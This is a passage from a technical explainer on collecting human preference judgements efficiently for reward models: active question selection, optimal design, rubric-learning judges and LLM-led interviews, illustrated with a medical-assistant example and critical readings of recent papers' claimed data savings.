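Here $z_i$ is the list of attribute differences between the two replies in question $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins. The inverse of this matrix approximates how uncertain the fitted weights will be. A D-optimal design is the set of questions that gives the matrix the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest for close comparisons, and the determinant is larger when the questions differ from each other.

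Suppose the current estimate is 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and the clinician has time for two more questions. Asking one question about accuracy alone and one about brevity alone gives a determinant of $0.045 \times 0.197$, or about 0.009. The first factor is small because the answer about accuracy is 95% predictable. Replacing the accuracy question with a choice between an accurate, long reply and an inaccurate, short one raises the determinant to $0.105 \times 0.197$, or about 0.021, and makes the region of plausible weights about a third smaller than with the first pair of questions. Asking this trade-off question twice would give a determinant of zero, because it measures only the difference between the two weights.

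A neural reward model usually ends in a weighted sum of internal features, so Shen and colleagues treat those features as the attributes. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found that classical design methods of this kind gave the best and most stable results.

They also tried comparing replies to different prompts and report that this made labelling significantly more efficient. One likely reason is that there are many more pairs to choose from. A hundred prompts with two replies each give 100 pairs if replies are compared only within a prompt, but 19,900 if any reply can be compared with any other. These comparisons also link the scores for different prompts, but it's unclear what a clinician means when she prefers a decent reply about a cold to a poor one about chest pain. She is probably judging how well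 each reply answers its own prompt, in which case the developer still doesn't know how much more an error matters in an emergency.

### Why structure makes selection stronger

Without any assumed structure, choosing questions carefully reduces the number needed by relatively little. Sorting the 16 kinds of reply takes 46 well-chosen comparisons if there are no errors. A developer who asked about random pairs would need about 113 of the 120 on average, roughly 2.5 times as many, because the questions must include every pair of neighbours in the final order.

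Now suppose that the reward falls by a fixed amount for each word, and the only unknown is how many extra words one more useful detail is worth, somewhere between 0 and 1,024. Each comparison shows whether that number is above or below some value. If each question halves the remaining range, ten error-free answers are enough to find the number to the nearest word. Questions in random order would take about 680 answers on average. Halving needs far fewer because every answer rules out half of the remaining values, including values that no question has tested.

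Wrong answers reduce this advantage. If a quarter of the answers are wrong regardless of the question, the developer needs at least 53 answers instead of ten. If people err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, answers to questions near the break-even point are nearly random. The estimate's error then shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, even with the best choice of questions. Choosing questions well still helps, but only by a constant factor.

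That factor can be large if the available questions are lopsided. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) considers a collection of prompts in which only one pair of replies reveals anything about a certain attribute. If there are 1,000 prompts, 100 random questions will miss the informative one about 90% of the time. An optimal design includes it as often as necessary. For a reward with $K$ attributes, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that an optimal design needs at most $K(K+1)/2$ different questions, which is 10 for four attributes and 55 for ten. With $n$ rounds of ratings, the largest squared prediction error is on the order of $K^2/n$, however many prompts there are. In the lopsided example, the same argument applied to random questions gives an error that grows with the number of prompts.

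Their design doesn't depend on the answers, so a developer can prepare all the questions in advance and a clinician can answer them in one sitting. But it can't skip questions whose answers have become predictable from earlier ones. The approach also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known attributes.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated annotator

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest saving, achieved while training a 9-billion-parameter language model. The model writes 16 replies to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks, called heads, on top of a shared body. The heads start from different random values, so their predictions differ where the judgements collected so far don't determine which reply is better. The system asks about the pair for which the heads' predicted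 probabilities vary the most. It updates both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 choices.

One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The heads varied least when comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and most when comparing "positive" with "Neutral." The first pair resembles the two wordings in the table above, where any preference would be nearly arbitrary. For the second pair, the annotator has to decide which answer is right.

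The resulting model, trained on fewer than 20,000 choices, performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. At the prices Skywork's team estimated, the choices would cost \$2,000 to \$14,000 instead of \$20,000 to \$140,000.

However, these choices were simulated using a much larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The same simulator also judged the finished models. Unlike the simulator, real annotators get tired, overlook things and disagree with each other, so the saving could well be smaller with them.

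Choosing the pair also accounts for only part of the gain. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons on replies from the starting model. The new method compares replies from the latest version, so the comparisons cover the kind of reply that training now has to improve. Asghari and colleagues found that the new method did much better than the ordinary one even when the system picked pairs at random. The new method also needed a small constant added to each training signal, because performance collapsed after a while without it.

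The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves until a million choices with the new method matched a billion with the old one. A billion is 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment provided, so even a slight error in the curve's shape could change the result enormously. They put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold on a narrower range of prompts, and this is probably a safer figure to plan with. (A later section covers how to check such claims.)

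### Near-ties or clear contrasts

Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth asking about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour pairs for which the better reply is still in doubt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Suppose a reward model has estimated the gaps in four pairs, each with a margin of error:

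| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Which rule selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 ± 1.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | Largest plausible gap (Melikidze and colleagues) |
| B | 2.5 ± 2.0 | 0.5 to 4.5 | Widest range |
| C | 0.8 ± 1.6 | −0.8 to 2.4 | Most doubt about which reply is better (Zhao and Jun) |
| D | 0.1 ± 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Closest tie |

Zhao and Jun score each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated gap from the margin, while one of Melikidze and colleagues' two rules adds the gap to the margin. Both rules therefore favour uncertain pairs. If the margins are two standard deviations, Google DeepMind's rule would also choose pair C.

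Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly with as few answers as possible. The range for pair B is wide but lies entirely above zero, so more answers about B wouldn't change which reply the model prefers. In their example, the developer can ask separately about $K$ attributes, one with a small weight $\epsilon$ and the rest with a weight of 1. A rule that always asks about the widest range needs on the order of $K/\epsilon^2$ answers, because it keeps asking about weights whose sign is already clear. Their rule needs on the order of $K + 1/\epsilon^2$. With ten attributes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

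They also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate procedure. Let $\lambda$ be the share of questions that goes to each pair, and $H_\lambda$ the average Fisher information per question. The difficulty of a problem is then

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\, \frac{z^{\top} H_{\lambda}^{-1} z}{(z\cdot w)^2}$$

where the numerator measures the uncertainty about a pair's gap and the denominator is the square of its true gap. The main term in the number of answers is proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun prove that no reliable method can do much better on this term unless some gaps are very large.

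The guarantee is of little use for planning a small elicitation. With four attributes, 120 pairs, a largest gap of 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires more than a million answers for the opening phase alone. The procedure must also repeat every question from its main phase, because the proof holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used for the final fit. Zhao and Jun instead simulated a practical version that starts with five answers per attribute and doesn't repeat the questions.

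On a public dataset of human preferences about chatbot replies, reward models trained using their simpler rule, the one in the table, predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design started well and then improved slowly, while asking about the closest ties started badly and caught up later. When the reward models picked the best of eight replies, the simpler rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the differences between methods were within the margin of error. In the simulation, asking about the closest ties did far worse than any other method, because 40 of the 100 pairs were close for much the same reason and took up most of the questions.

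Ordering every pair correctly is a questionable goal for a reward model. In the example with ten attributes, about 100 of the 110 units of effort go to the attribute worth 0.1 points. If the model gets the sign of that weight wrong, it assigns the attribute −0.1 points instead of 0.1, and with $\beta = 1$ the odds between two replies change by about 20%. A developer who trains on expected reward would usually do better to use those answers to estimate larger weights.

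Melikidze and colleagues judge a set of comparisons by how well models perform after training on it. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote replies, and a selection rule picked two of the replies to compare. Besides the rule in the table, they propose one that randomly draws two plausible sets of scores for the replies, then takes the best reply under one set and the worst under the other. The table shows the results after about 60,000 comparisons, in points on a 100-point scale. The fine-tuned models learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

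| Pair selected for each prompt | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random replies | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two replies that are probably among the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Probable best and probable worst, from random draws | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's reply and a tiny model's, without a judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

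Differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned models or 2 points for the reward models may be due to chance. Pairs with large gaps clearly worked best for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of them outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that a sixth of the data is enough. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

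The method in the last row of the table suggests why large gaps help with fine-tuning. It collects no human judgements and assumes that the model with 32 billion parameters wrote a better reply than the one with 0.6 billion. Fine-tuning makes the language model more likely to write like the preferred reply and less likely to write like the other, so a strong contrast between the two texts is useful even when the better reply is obvious. A developer who is short of human judgements could often skip asking people which reply is better.

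For fine-tuning, then, the two approaches don't really conflict, because a developer can ask people about doubtful pairs and add obvious contrasts without asking anyone. But pairs with large gaps also produced somewhat better reward models than uncertain pairs did, which the information formula doesn't predict. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to noisier labels on near-ties. Their labels came from a language model that rated each reply on four qualities, so a small error in one rating could decide a close comparison.

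Whether people have the same problem depends on how carefully they judge close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, near-ties are the most informative even though people make more errors on them, with $p(1-p) = 0.25$ for an even match and 0.105 for a gap of 2. But people may also pay less attention to subtle differences, as the previous section discussed. If they are half as sensitive to the reward on near-ties, the information falls to a quarter, or 0.0625, and the pair with the gap of 2 becomes the better question. The two are equally good when sensitivity on near-ties is about 65% of normal. People also take longer over close comparisons, so a developer who pays by the hour has more reason to choose clearer pairs.

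A short pilot can settle this for a particular group of clinicians. The developer asks them a few dozen close and moderately clear comparisons, then repeats the same comparisons some days later. If their answers to the close pairs are no more consistent than chance, it makes sense to avoid pairs like D and ask about pairs like C, where the gap may turn out to be large.

### Aiming questions at what is unresolved

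Which comparisons to ask depends heavily on what the developer believes at the start. Merker and colleagues study a robot that has already learned from ten demonstrations, in which the teacher attended to some features of the task and neglected others. For example, a teacher showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person. If the robot treats everything it learned as equally reliable, it will waste early questions correcting its own mistakes.

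Merker and colleagues start from an existing method for diagnosing which features the demonstrations taught well. Their informed prior then treats three kinds of feature differently:

- **Well-taught features** keep their estimated weights and the uncertainty around them.
- **Neglected features** lose their estimates, so that no weight is more plausible than another beforehand.
- **Irrelevant features**, which a language model identifies from a description of the task, get weights close to zero.

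The robot then chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so it asks about those without further instruction.

In simulations of two tasks with four relevant features each, the researchers varied which features were neglected, covering every single feature and every pair. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 movements that its learned reward ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 cases, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than standard active querying after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in one case with two neglected features. Most of the gain seems to have come from discarding the misleading estimates, since handling only the irrelevant features helped less.

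The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask her to focus on that. Twelve people tried this in a simulated version of the coffee task. Each answered ten questions for each of two neglected features, with and without the informed prior and with and without an explanation. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and using both improved it by more than their separate gains combined. With an explanation, participants found the questions easier and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without one. They didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature against the others.

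The study's conditions were favourable, because the researchers told participants which four objectives mattered, simulated the demonstrations and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where the robot had to work out for itself which features were neglected, it sometimes mistakenly discarded a good estimate and then needed several questions to recover it. When only one feature was neglected, explanations also stopped helping after a few questions. A person who looks only at the distance to the human can't teach the robot how to weigh that distance against the laptop. It therefore seems sensible to direct the person's attention at first and ask for overall judgements later.

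The same idea works for a medical assistant whose weights come from stated preferences. The developer can keep the weights that passed their checks, widen the uncertainty for those that failed, and leave the rest open. For a comparison that currently has even odds and depends on a single weight, the expected information gain is about 0.33 bits if that weight's standard deviation is 2 points, but about 0.006 bits if it is 0.18 points. The system will therefore ask about the open weights first and hardly ever about the others. Before each question, the developer can tell the clinician which attribute is in doubt.

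### Questions that selection never asks

This efficiency becomes a weakness when the model is wrong. If a mistaken lottery answer leads the model to estimate the value of accuracy at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.18, when the true value is 2, the expected gain from asking about accuracy will be almost zero, and the error can remain after hundreds of well-chosen questions.

Missing attributes are even harder to find. The calm and the frightening reply about a cold, described earlier, have identical attribute scores, so the expected gain from comparing them is zero and the system will never select that pair. Random selection would occasionally include such a pair, about once in 16 comparisons if all the kinds of reply are equally common. A reward model that reads the full text is less prone to this problem, because its heads can score replies differently based on features that nobody listed.

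Selected comparisons can also mislead anyone who uses them for another purpose. Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't distort the fitted weights much if the model is correct, but if the model is too simple, the weights fit the pairs that the system happened to ask about, as in the earlier example of brevity in accurate and inaccurate replies. Estimates of the clinicians' reliability would also be too low. Careful clinicians would look as if they were guessing on pairs where the better reply wins only 55% of the time, because two independent answers to such a pair agree just 50.5% of the time.

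Data that work well for one training method can also work poorly for another. The pairs from a large and a tiny model produced weak reward models, and they lost their advantage when Melikidze and colleagues used two other fine-tuning methods.

A simple precaution is to draw perhaps one question in five at random from the replies the assistant produces, and to add a few pairs with identical attribute scores. Out of 100 questions, this leaves about 75 for active selection. If the model's accuracy on the random questions is noticeably lower than its predicted probabilities imply, the developer should look for a missing attribute or an overconfident weight before asking more questions.

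## Extending a few judgements with a language model

Training needs a score for far more replies than a clinician can review, however well the developer chooses the questions. A judge model can evaluate the rest. This is a language model that reads a prompt and several replies, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and picks the best reply. The clinician's answers are then needed only to produce the rubric, which the judge applies to all the other replies.

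This works if the judge can already recognise most of what people value, so that human judgements only select and correct criteria that a language model could have written by itself. In symbols, with $R$ for a rubric,

$$P(R \mid \text{answers}) \propto P_{\text{model}}(R)\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid R)$$

where $P_{\text{model}}(R)$ is how often the language model would propose that rubric unprompted by any answers. If it proposes the right one once in 16 attempts, the answers have to supply four bits. With a quarter of the answers wrong, that takes at least 21 of them. If it proposes the right one once in a million attempts, at least 106 answers are necessary, and if it never does, no number of answers will help.

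### A rubric from 70 comparisons

The method with the smallest number of comparisons is Auto-Rubric, from October 2025. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, train no model at all. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Show a language model a prompt, two replies and the label that says which one people preferred, and ask for criteria that explain the preference.
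2. Have the model compare the two replies using those criteria, and check its choice against the label.
3. If the choice is wrong, tell the model what went wrong and ask for better criteria, up to ten times.
4. After every ten pairs, pool the new criteria with the earlier ones and keep a small, varied core set.
5. Stop when two batches in a row add almost nothing new to the core set.
6. Have the model arrange the core set under five headings, each with a few concrete checks.

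The fourth step turns each criterion into an embedding (a list of numbers) and then adds criteria one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the set's coding rate:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}\,E^{\top}E\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria in the set, the columns of $E$ are their embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a set of one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises the rate by 0.29, adding a near-duplicate (similarity 0.9) raises it by 0.07, and adding an exact copy leaves it unchanged. The coding rate is therefore higher for more varied sets, but it doesn't depend on how important a criterion is or how often it leads to the right choice.

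On a dataset of human preferences, the procedure stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of principles governs human preferences. More cautiously, the result may show only that the language model had run out of new kinds of criteria to propose, which would also happen if people cared about something missing from its proposals.

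The checking step is also a weaker test than it looks. The model's first criteria picked the preferred reply in 86% of the pairs, and revision raised this to 96%. But some human labels are wrong. If 15% were wrong, criteria that fit 96% of the labels would also fit at least 70% of the wrong ones. A language model can find a plausible reason for almost any choice, so a criterion that explains one label is weak evidence that anyone holds it.

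### What the 70 pairs contributed

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on RewardBench 2, where the judge usually has to pick the best of four replies. They compared it with several alternatives that used the same judges. Experts had written one of these, a prompt adapted from the benchmark Arena-Hard, without using any of the pairs. Another was Inverse Constitutional AI, a 2024 method that also has a language model infer written principles from comparisons.

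| Judge | No rubric | Five judged pairs as examples | Ready-made expert prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Rubric from 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3% | 74.9% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 73.1% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
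| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 86.9% |

All six judges scored higher with the learned rubric than with no rubric, by 4.7 points on average. The ready-made prompt raised scores by 3.8 points without using any pairs, and two of the judges did better with it than with the learned rubric. The 70 pairs therefore added about one point on this benchmark. When scores were averaged over this benchmark and three others, all six judges did better with the learned rubric than with the ready-made prompt, by 1.8 points on average.

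Even this small advantage may not come from the human judgements. Only one of the two prompts drew on the pairs, but the prompts also differ in wording and layout. Xie and colleagues also learned a rubric from comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled, and it averaged only about half a point lower over the four benchmarks. When they repeated the procedure five times with different pairs, the scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less. Checking the criteria against the labels, rather than revising them blindly, added 0.3 points on this benchmark but 2.3 on RM-Bench, which pairs good replies with worse ones that look more polished.

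This is to be expected, because seventy choices convey at most 70 bits of information, less than nine letters take up in a computer file. If a quarter of the choices are wrong, they convey only about 13 bits. The rubric runs to several hundred words, so nearly all of its content must come from the language model and the texts of the replies.

A ready-made prompt isn't always a good one. Another expert prompt, adapted from the benchmark MT-Bench, lowered the scores of four of the six judges and took GPT-4o from 72.0% to 64.6%. A developer needs some judged pairs to find out which prompt works, so comparing 70 pairs with none understates how many judgements it takes to choose a ready-made prompt well.

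In the paper's main comparison, Qwen3-8B guided by the rubric scored 80.9%, while a Skywork reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues say their method used about 370,000 times less data. But Skywork's annotators probably produced only 80,000 to 120,000 of the labels, so the number of human judgements fell by a factor of 1,100 to 1,700. Qwen3's own training probably also relied on human judgements, which are not included in these figures.

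The judge's scores may not be comparable with those of trained reward models either. For Qwen3-32B, the paper reports overall scores of 75.6% without the rubric and 82.3% with it, but the plain averages of the benchmark's six categories are 70.9% and 79.4%. If the published scores of trained reward models are plain averages, the comparison favours the judges. Half of the rise in the plain average comes from the category of ambiguous cases called ties, where accuracy rose from 57% to 82%. The judge also took a majority vote over ten attempts at each question, which takes much more computation than a single pass through a reward model.

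The highest-scoring trained reward model in the comparison reached 86.5%. Skywork built it on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's small language model. When Xie and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge, it scored 43.8% without a rubric and 45.4% with one. A rubric from the same 70 pairs had raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.5 points. A rubric can apparently help a judge use an ability it already has, but it can't replace training when the judge lacks that ability.

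A more relevant test for a developer is whether the judge's choices are good enough to train on. Xie and colleagues used their judge to label pairs of replies, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on those labels. On Arena-Hard, the chatbot won 54.2% of its comparisons with a reference model, while one trained with a Skywork reward model won 55.1%. After a correction for length and formatting, the figures were 57.0% and 50.3%. These results are encouraging, although language models also judged these comparisons.

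### Training the rubric writer

One fixed rubric has to serve every prompt. Several methods from 2026 instead train a language model to write a new rubric for each prompt, which takes more comparisons.

In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large teacher model analyses the preferred and the rejected reply, quoting the passages that support each point, and turns the differences into a rubric of a few short rules. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the preferred reply. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns from 3,000 examples to write such rubrics. In one test, the prompt asked for an executive summary, and an unaided judge preferred a long, heavily formatted reply that broke off mid-sentence. The judge chose the short reply when given a rubric that required a complete summary.

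An untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks with these rubrics and 76.4% without them. The average was 79.0% when the teacher wrote its training rubrics in one step, without analysing the replies first. Using only 1,000 examples lowered the average from 85.8% to 85.6%, and using 12,000 raised it to 86.0%. Fine-tuning the judge on another 3,000 examples brought it to 87.0%.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn. The judge first learns to pick the preferred reply using rubrics from a fixed writer. The writer is then rewarded whenever its rubric leads the judge, now fixed, to the preferred reply. The average score was 74.8% with this order and 72.4% when the writer was trained first, probably because an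 unreliable judge gives the writer misleading feedback. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics averaged 58.9%. After a warm-up on examples of rubrics and judgements written by language models, training used the general-purpose part of a collection of about 35,600 pairs.

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had Qwen3-8B write five rubrics for each of a set of difficult pairs and asked GPT-5 to grade them. On 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric, a judge built on the same model was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. (GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred reply from the other, so some of this difference is true by definition.)

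C2 teaches the judge when to ignore a rubric. For each training pair, it generates 16 rubrics and measures how far each one moves the judge towards or away from the labelled answer. The rubric writer learns to produce rubrics like the most helpful one. The judge learns to label rubrics as helpful or misleading, and ignores those it labels misleading when comparing the replies. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell from 76% to 70%.

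The C2 experiments used 5,000 pairs. With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. With a weaker model, Tulu3-8B, C2 averaged 58.3% and the judge without rubrics averaged 55.0%. Giving the weaker judge rubrics written by Qwen3-32B raised its average from 55.0% to 70.4%, more than four times the improvement from C2, which used the 5,000 pairs to improve the weaker model's own rubrics.

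Three of these papers report results for Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, which allows a rough comparison:

| Method | Pairs used | Without a rubric | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| CDRRM, untrained judge | 3,000 | 74.7% | 86.1% |
| C2 | 5,000 | 80.1% | 87.8% |

The final scores are within about two points of each other, but the baseline scores for nominally the same model differ by twelve. Xie and colleagues let the judge reason at length before answering, and such differences in setup probably explain most of the gap. CDRRM's 11-point gain therefore mostly reflects a weak baseline, and a judge that reasons first does about as well without a rubric. These results are no evidence that thousands of pairs produce a better rubric than 70 do.

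The number of pairs in these studies is also a poor measure of human effort. GPT-4 labelled the 5,000 pairs in the C2 experiments, and the collection behind CDRRM and Rubric-ARM mixes human and machine labels. The papers show how far a language model can extend a set of labels, without showing that a few thousand clinicians' answers would have the same effect.

Writing a separate rubric for each pair can also produce cyclic verdicts (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), which no reward function can represent. The rubric writers in CDRRM and C2 see both replies before they choose the criteria, so the criteria applied to a reply can change depending on which reply it is compared with. The Rubric-ARM writer sees only the prompt, so the same criteria apply to all replies to that prompt.

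Even then, a judge that only picks winners ranks replies without measuring how much better one is than another. For reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues have the judge compare each new reply with a fixed reference reply twice, swapping the order in which the two appear. The reward is 1 if the new reply wins both times, ½ if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. A reply that leaves out the ambulance and a reply that is only slightly clumsy may both lose twice and get the same reward. The developer still has to use lottery questions or some other source to find out how much worse one is than the other.

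### Letting a model ask the questions

Seventy arbitrary comparisons may say little about emergencies, and a clinician could describe what she wants much faster than a model can infer it. But she may not think of everything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, therefore have a language model interview the person. They call the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model sees the conversation so far and asks one of three kinds of question, depending on its instructions:

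- **Open questions**, such as what someone's hobbies are and why they enjoy them.
- **Yes/no questions**, such as whether someone likes reading about health.
- **Invented cases**, such as an article about fusion cuisine that the person can accept or reject.

After the conversation, a language model takes the full transcript as input and predicts what the person would decide in new cases. This involves no fitting of weights, so the prediction depends on how the model interprets the person's answers.

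Li and colleagues gave each participant five minutes. They tested the approach on recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and checking email addresses. Participants judged the test cases themselves, including 16 articles and 28 situations involving bread. The study mainly compared the approach with letting people write their own instructions and having them label examples selected by an algorithm. Open questions led to more accurate predictions than either alternative for articles and email addresses, and matched written instructions for the moral question. Participants also found the interview less effort, and it raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

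An annotator would produce between one and 30 labels in five minutes at the speeds Skywork's team estimated. The interview therefore seems a good use of a clinician's first few minutes, though the study covered simple decisions by individuals and didn't train a chatbot on the results. Unrestricted conversation worked less well in early trials because the model repeated itself or followed the latest answer away from the task, so the researchers limited each interview to one kind of question.

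Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, another approach from 2025, builds a personal reward from selected examples of a system's behaviour and the person's reflections on them in conversation. Showing examples makes sense because people often can't state a preference until they see a case that violates it.

For the medical assistant, an interview could produce the conditional statements of the running example in four answers:

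| Topic of the question | The clinician's answer | Statements to record |
|---|---|---|
| A good reply to crushing chest pain | It should tell the person to get help at once, in as few words as possible | In an emergency, urging a visit is better and short is better |
| Whether the same holds for a three-day cold | No, a visit is unnecessary, and people want an explanation | In a routine case, urging a visit is worse and short is worse |
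| Whether a reply should mention its uncertainty | Only if it may be wrong, because doubts about a correct reply confuse people | Stating uncertainty is better if the reply is inaccurate and worse if it is accurate |
| Whether an inaccurate reply is ever preferable | Never | Accurate is better |

These four answers contain all seven statements and show what each one depends on, which took eleven judgements before. But counting answers understates the clinician's work, because most of them contain several judgements. The clinician should also confirm each statement, since a model may write down a likely statement instead of what the clinician said, and these seven confirmations bring the total back to eleven.

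The model's main advantage is that it can suggest exceptions. The clinician had overlooked an exception for long replies in an emergency that don't urge a visit, and finding it took up to four comparisons. A model prompted to look for exceptions during the interview could propose this case directly and need only one answer. Comparisons against different backgrounds are still necessary to find any exceptions the model misses.

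A developer can also turn the seven statements into a numerical reward as before, instead of keeping them in the judge's prompt, and use a language model only to score the attributes. This takes more answers than giving the judge the transcript, but leaves the judge far fewer decisions to make.

### When the judge decides instead of the clinician

A judge always picks a reply, even where its rubric gives no guidance. The rubric that Xie and colleagues learned from human preferences calls for both concise wording and comprehensive coverage with concrete details, but has no rule for when one should give way to the other. A judge that uses it for the medical assistant will have to decide without guidance whether a reply about chest pain should be short. The rubric also favors admitting uncertainty over guessing, but has nothing about needless doubts in a correct reply or about urging people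 to see a doctor. It covers perhaps two of the clinician's seven statements.

It also has no weights. When the researchers removed one heading at a time, accuracy fell by 7.1 points without clarity and structure and by 4.4 points without factual accuracy. That may be reasonable for everyday conversations with a chatbot, but a hospital would presumably want a different balance.

A developer can check, without asking anyone, whether a statement in the rubric affects the judge. Suppose the rubric says that short replies are better in an emergency. The developer reverses the statement and has the judge compare the same long and short replies again. If the verdicts stay the same, they reflect a preference the judge already had, and the clinician's answer had no effect on them.

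Different judges also read vague criteria differently. "Responds appropriately to urgency" is more open to interpretation than "tells the reader to call an ambulance in the first sentence". Even within one model family, the same learned rubric raised the RM-Bench scores of Qwen3-8B (from 86.9% to 88.3%) and Qwen3-32B (from 85.7% to 88.1%) but lowered the score of Qwen3-14B (from 87.7% to 83.2%). Xie and colleagues found that rubrics written by Claude 4 Sonnet, the best judge in one of their comparisons, helped other judges less than rubrics written by Qwen3-32B. A developer who replaces the judge with a newer model may therefore change the reward even if the rubric stays the same.

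Unusual preferences are the hardest to preserve. If one clinician in ten holds a view that matters in one pair out of ten, it affects about one judgement in a hundred, and the chance that none of 70 pairs reveals it is 49%. If it does appear, it could still be lost when the core set is selected. For example, a criterion in favour of stating uncertainty and one against it use nearly the same words, so their embeddings may be very similar. The coding rate would then treat the minority's criterion as a duplicate of the majority's.

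Safeguards against bad rubrics can make this worse by leading the judge to dismiss the clinician's rule when it contradicts what a language model would have assumed, which is when the rule is most valuable. In C2, a rubric counts as misleading if it moves the judge away from the labelled answer, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. If GPT-4 usually prefers replies that state their uncertainty, the judge may learn to dismiss the clinician's rule against needless doubts and compare the replies without it.

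The clinician's time is therefore best spent where the model's guesses are doubtful. A developer could have two unrelated language models fill in the preference tables, then ask the clinician first about the rows where they disagree. She needs to check some of the other rows too, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In the medical example, both might well favour urging everyone to see a doctor, including the person who has had a cold for three days.

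## Checking the reward model and the claimed saving

Different language models can make the same mistake, so a developer needs to check the reward model against human judgements that weren't used to build it.

The basic check is to draw pairs of replies at random from what the assistant produces, ask clinicians which reply is better, and count how often the reward ranks the pair the same way. If the agreement rate is $q$ and there are $n$ comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. At 80% agreement, this gives:

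| Fresh comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,600 | 2 points |

Even a rough check therefore takes 100 answers, four times the 25 used to produce the numbers in the medical example. The margins are also too narrow if a few people give all the answers. If five clinicians make 20 comparisons each and answers from the same clinician have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin for 100 comparisons grows from 8 points to 11.

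An agreement rate of 80% can be excellent or poor, depending on how often the clinicians are wrong. If they err on a quarter of the pairs, a perfect reward agrees with them only 75% of the time, and a reward that is right about 90% of pairs agrees 70% of the time. A hundred comparisons can't reliably distinguish the two. Repeating some comparisons gives an estimate of the clinicians' error rate, but beyond that, asking about new pairs is slightly more efficient than asking three clinicians about the same one.

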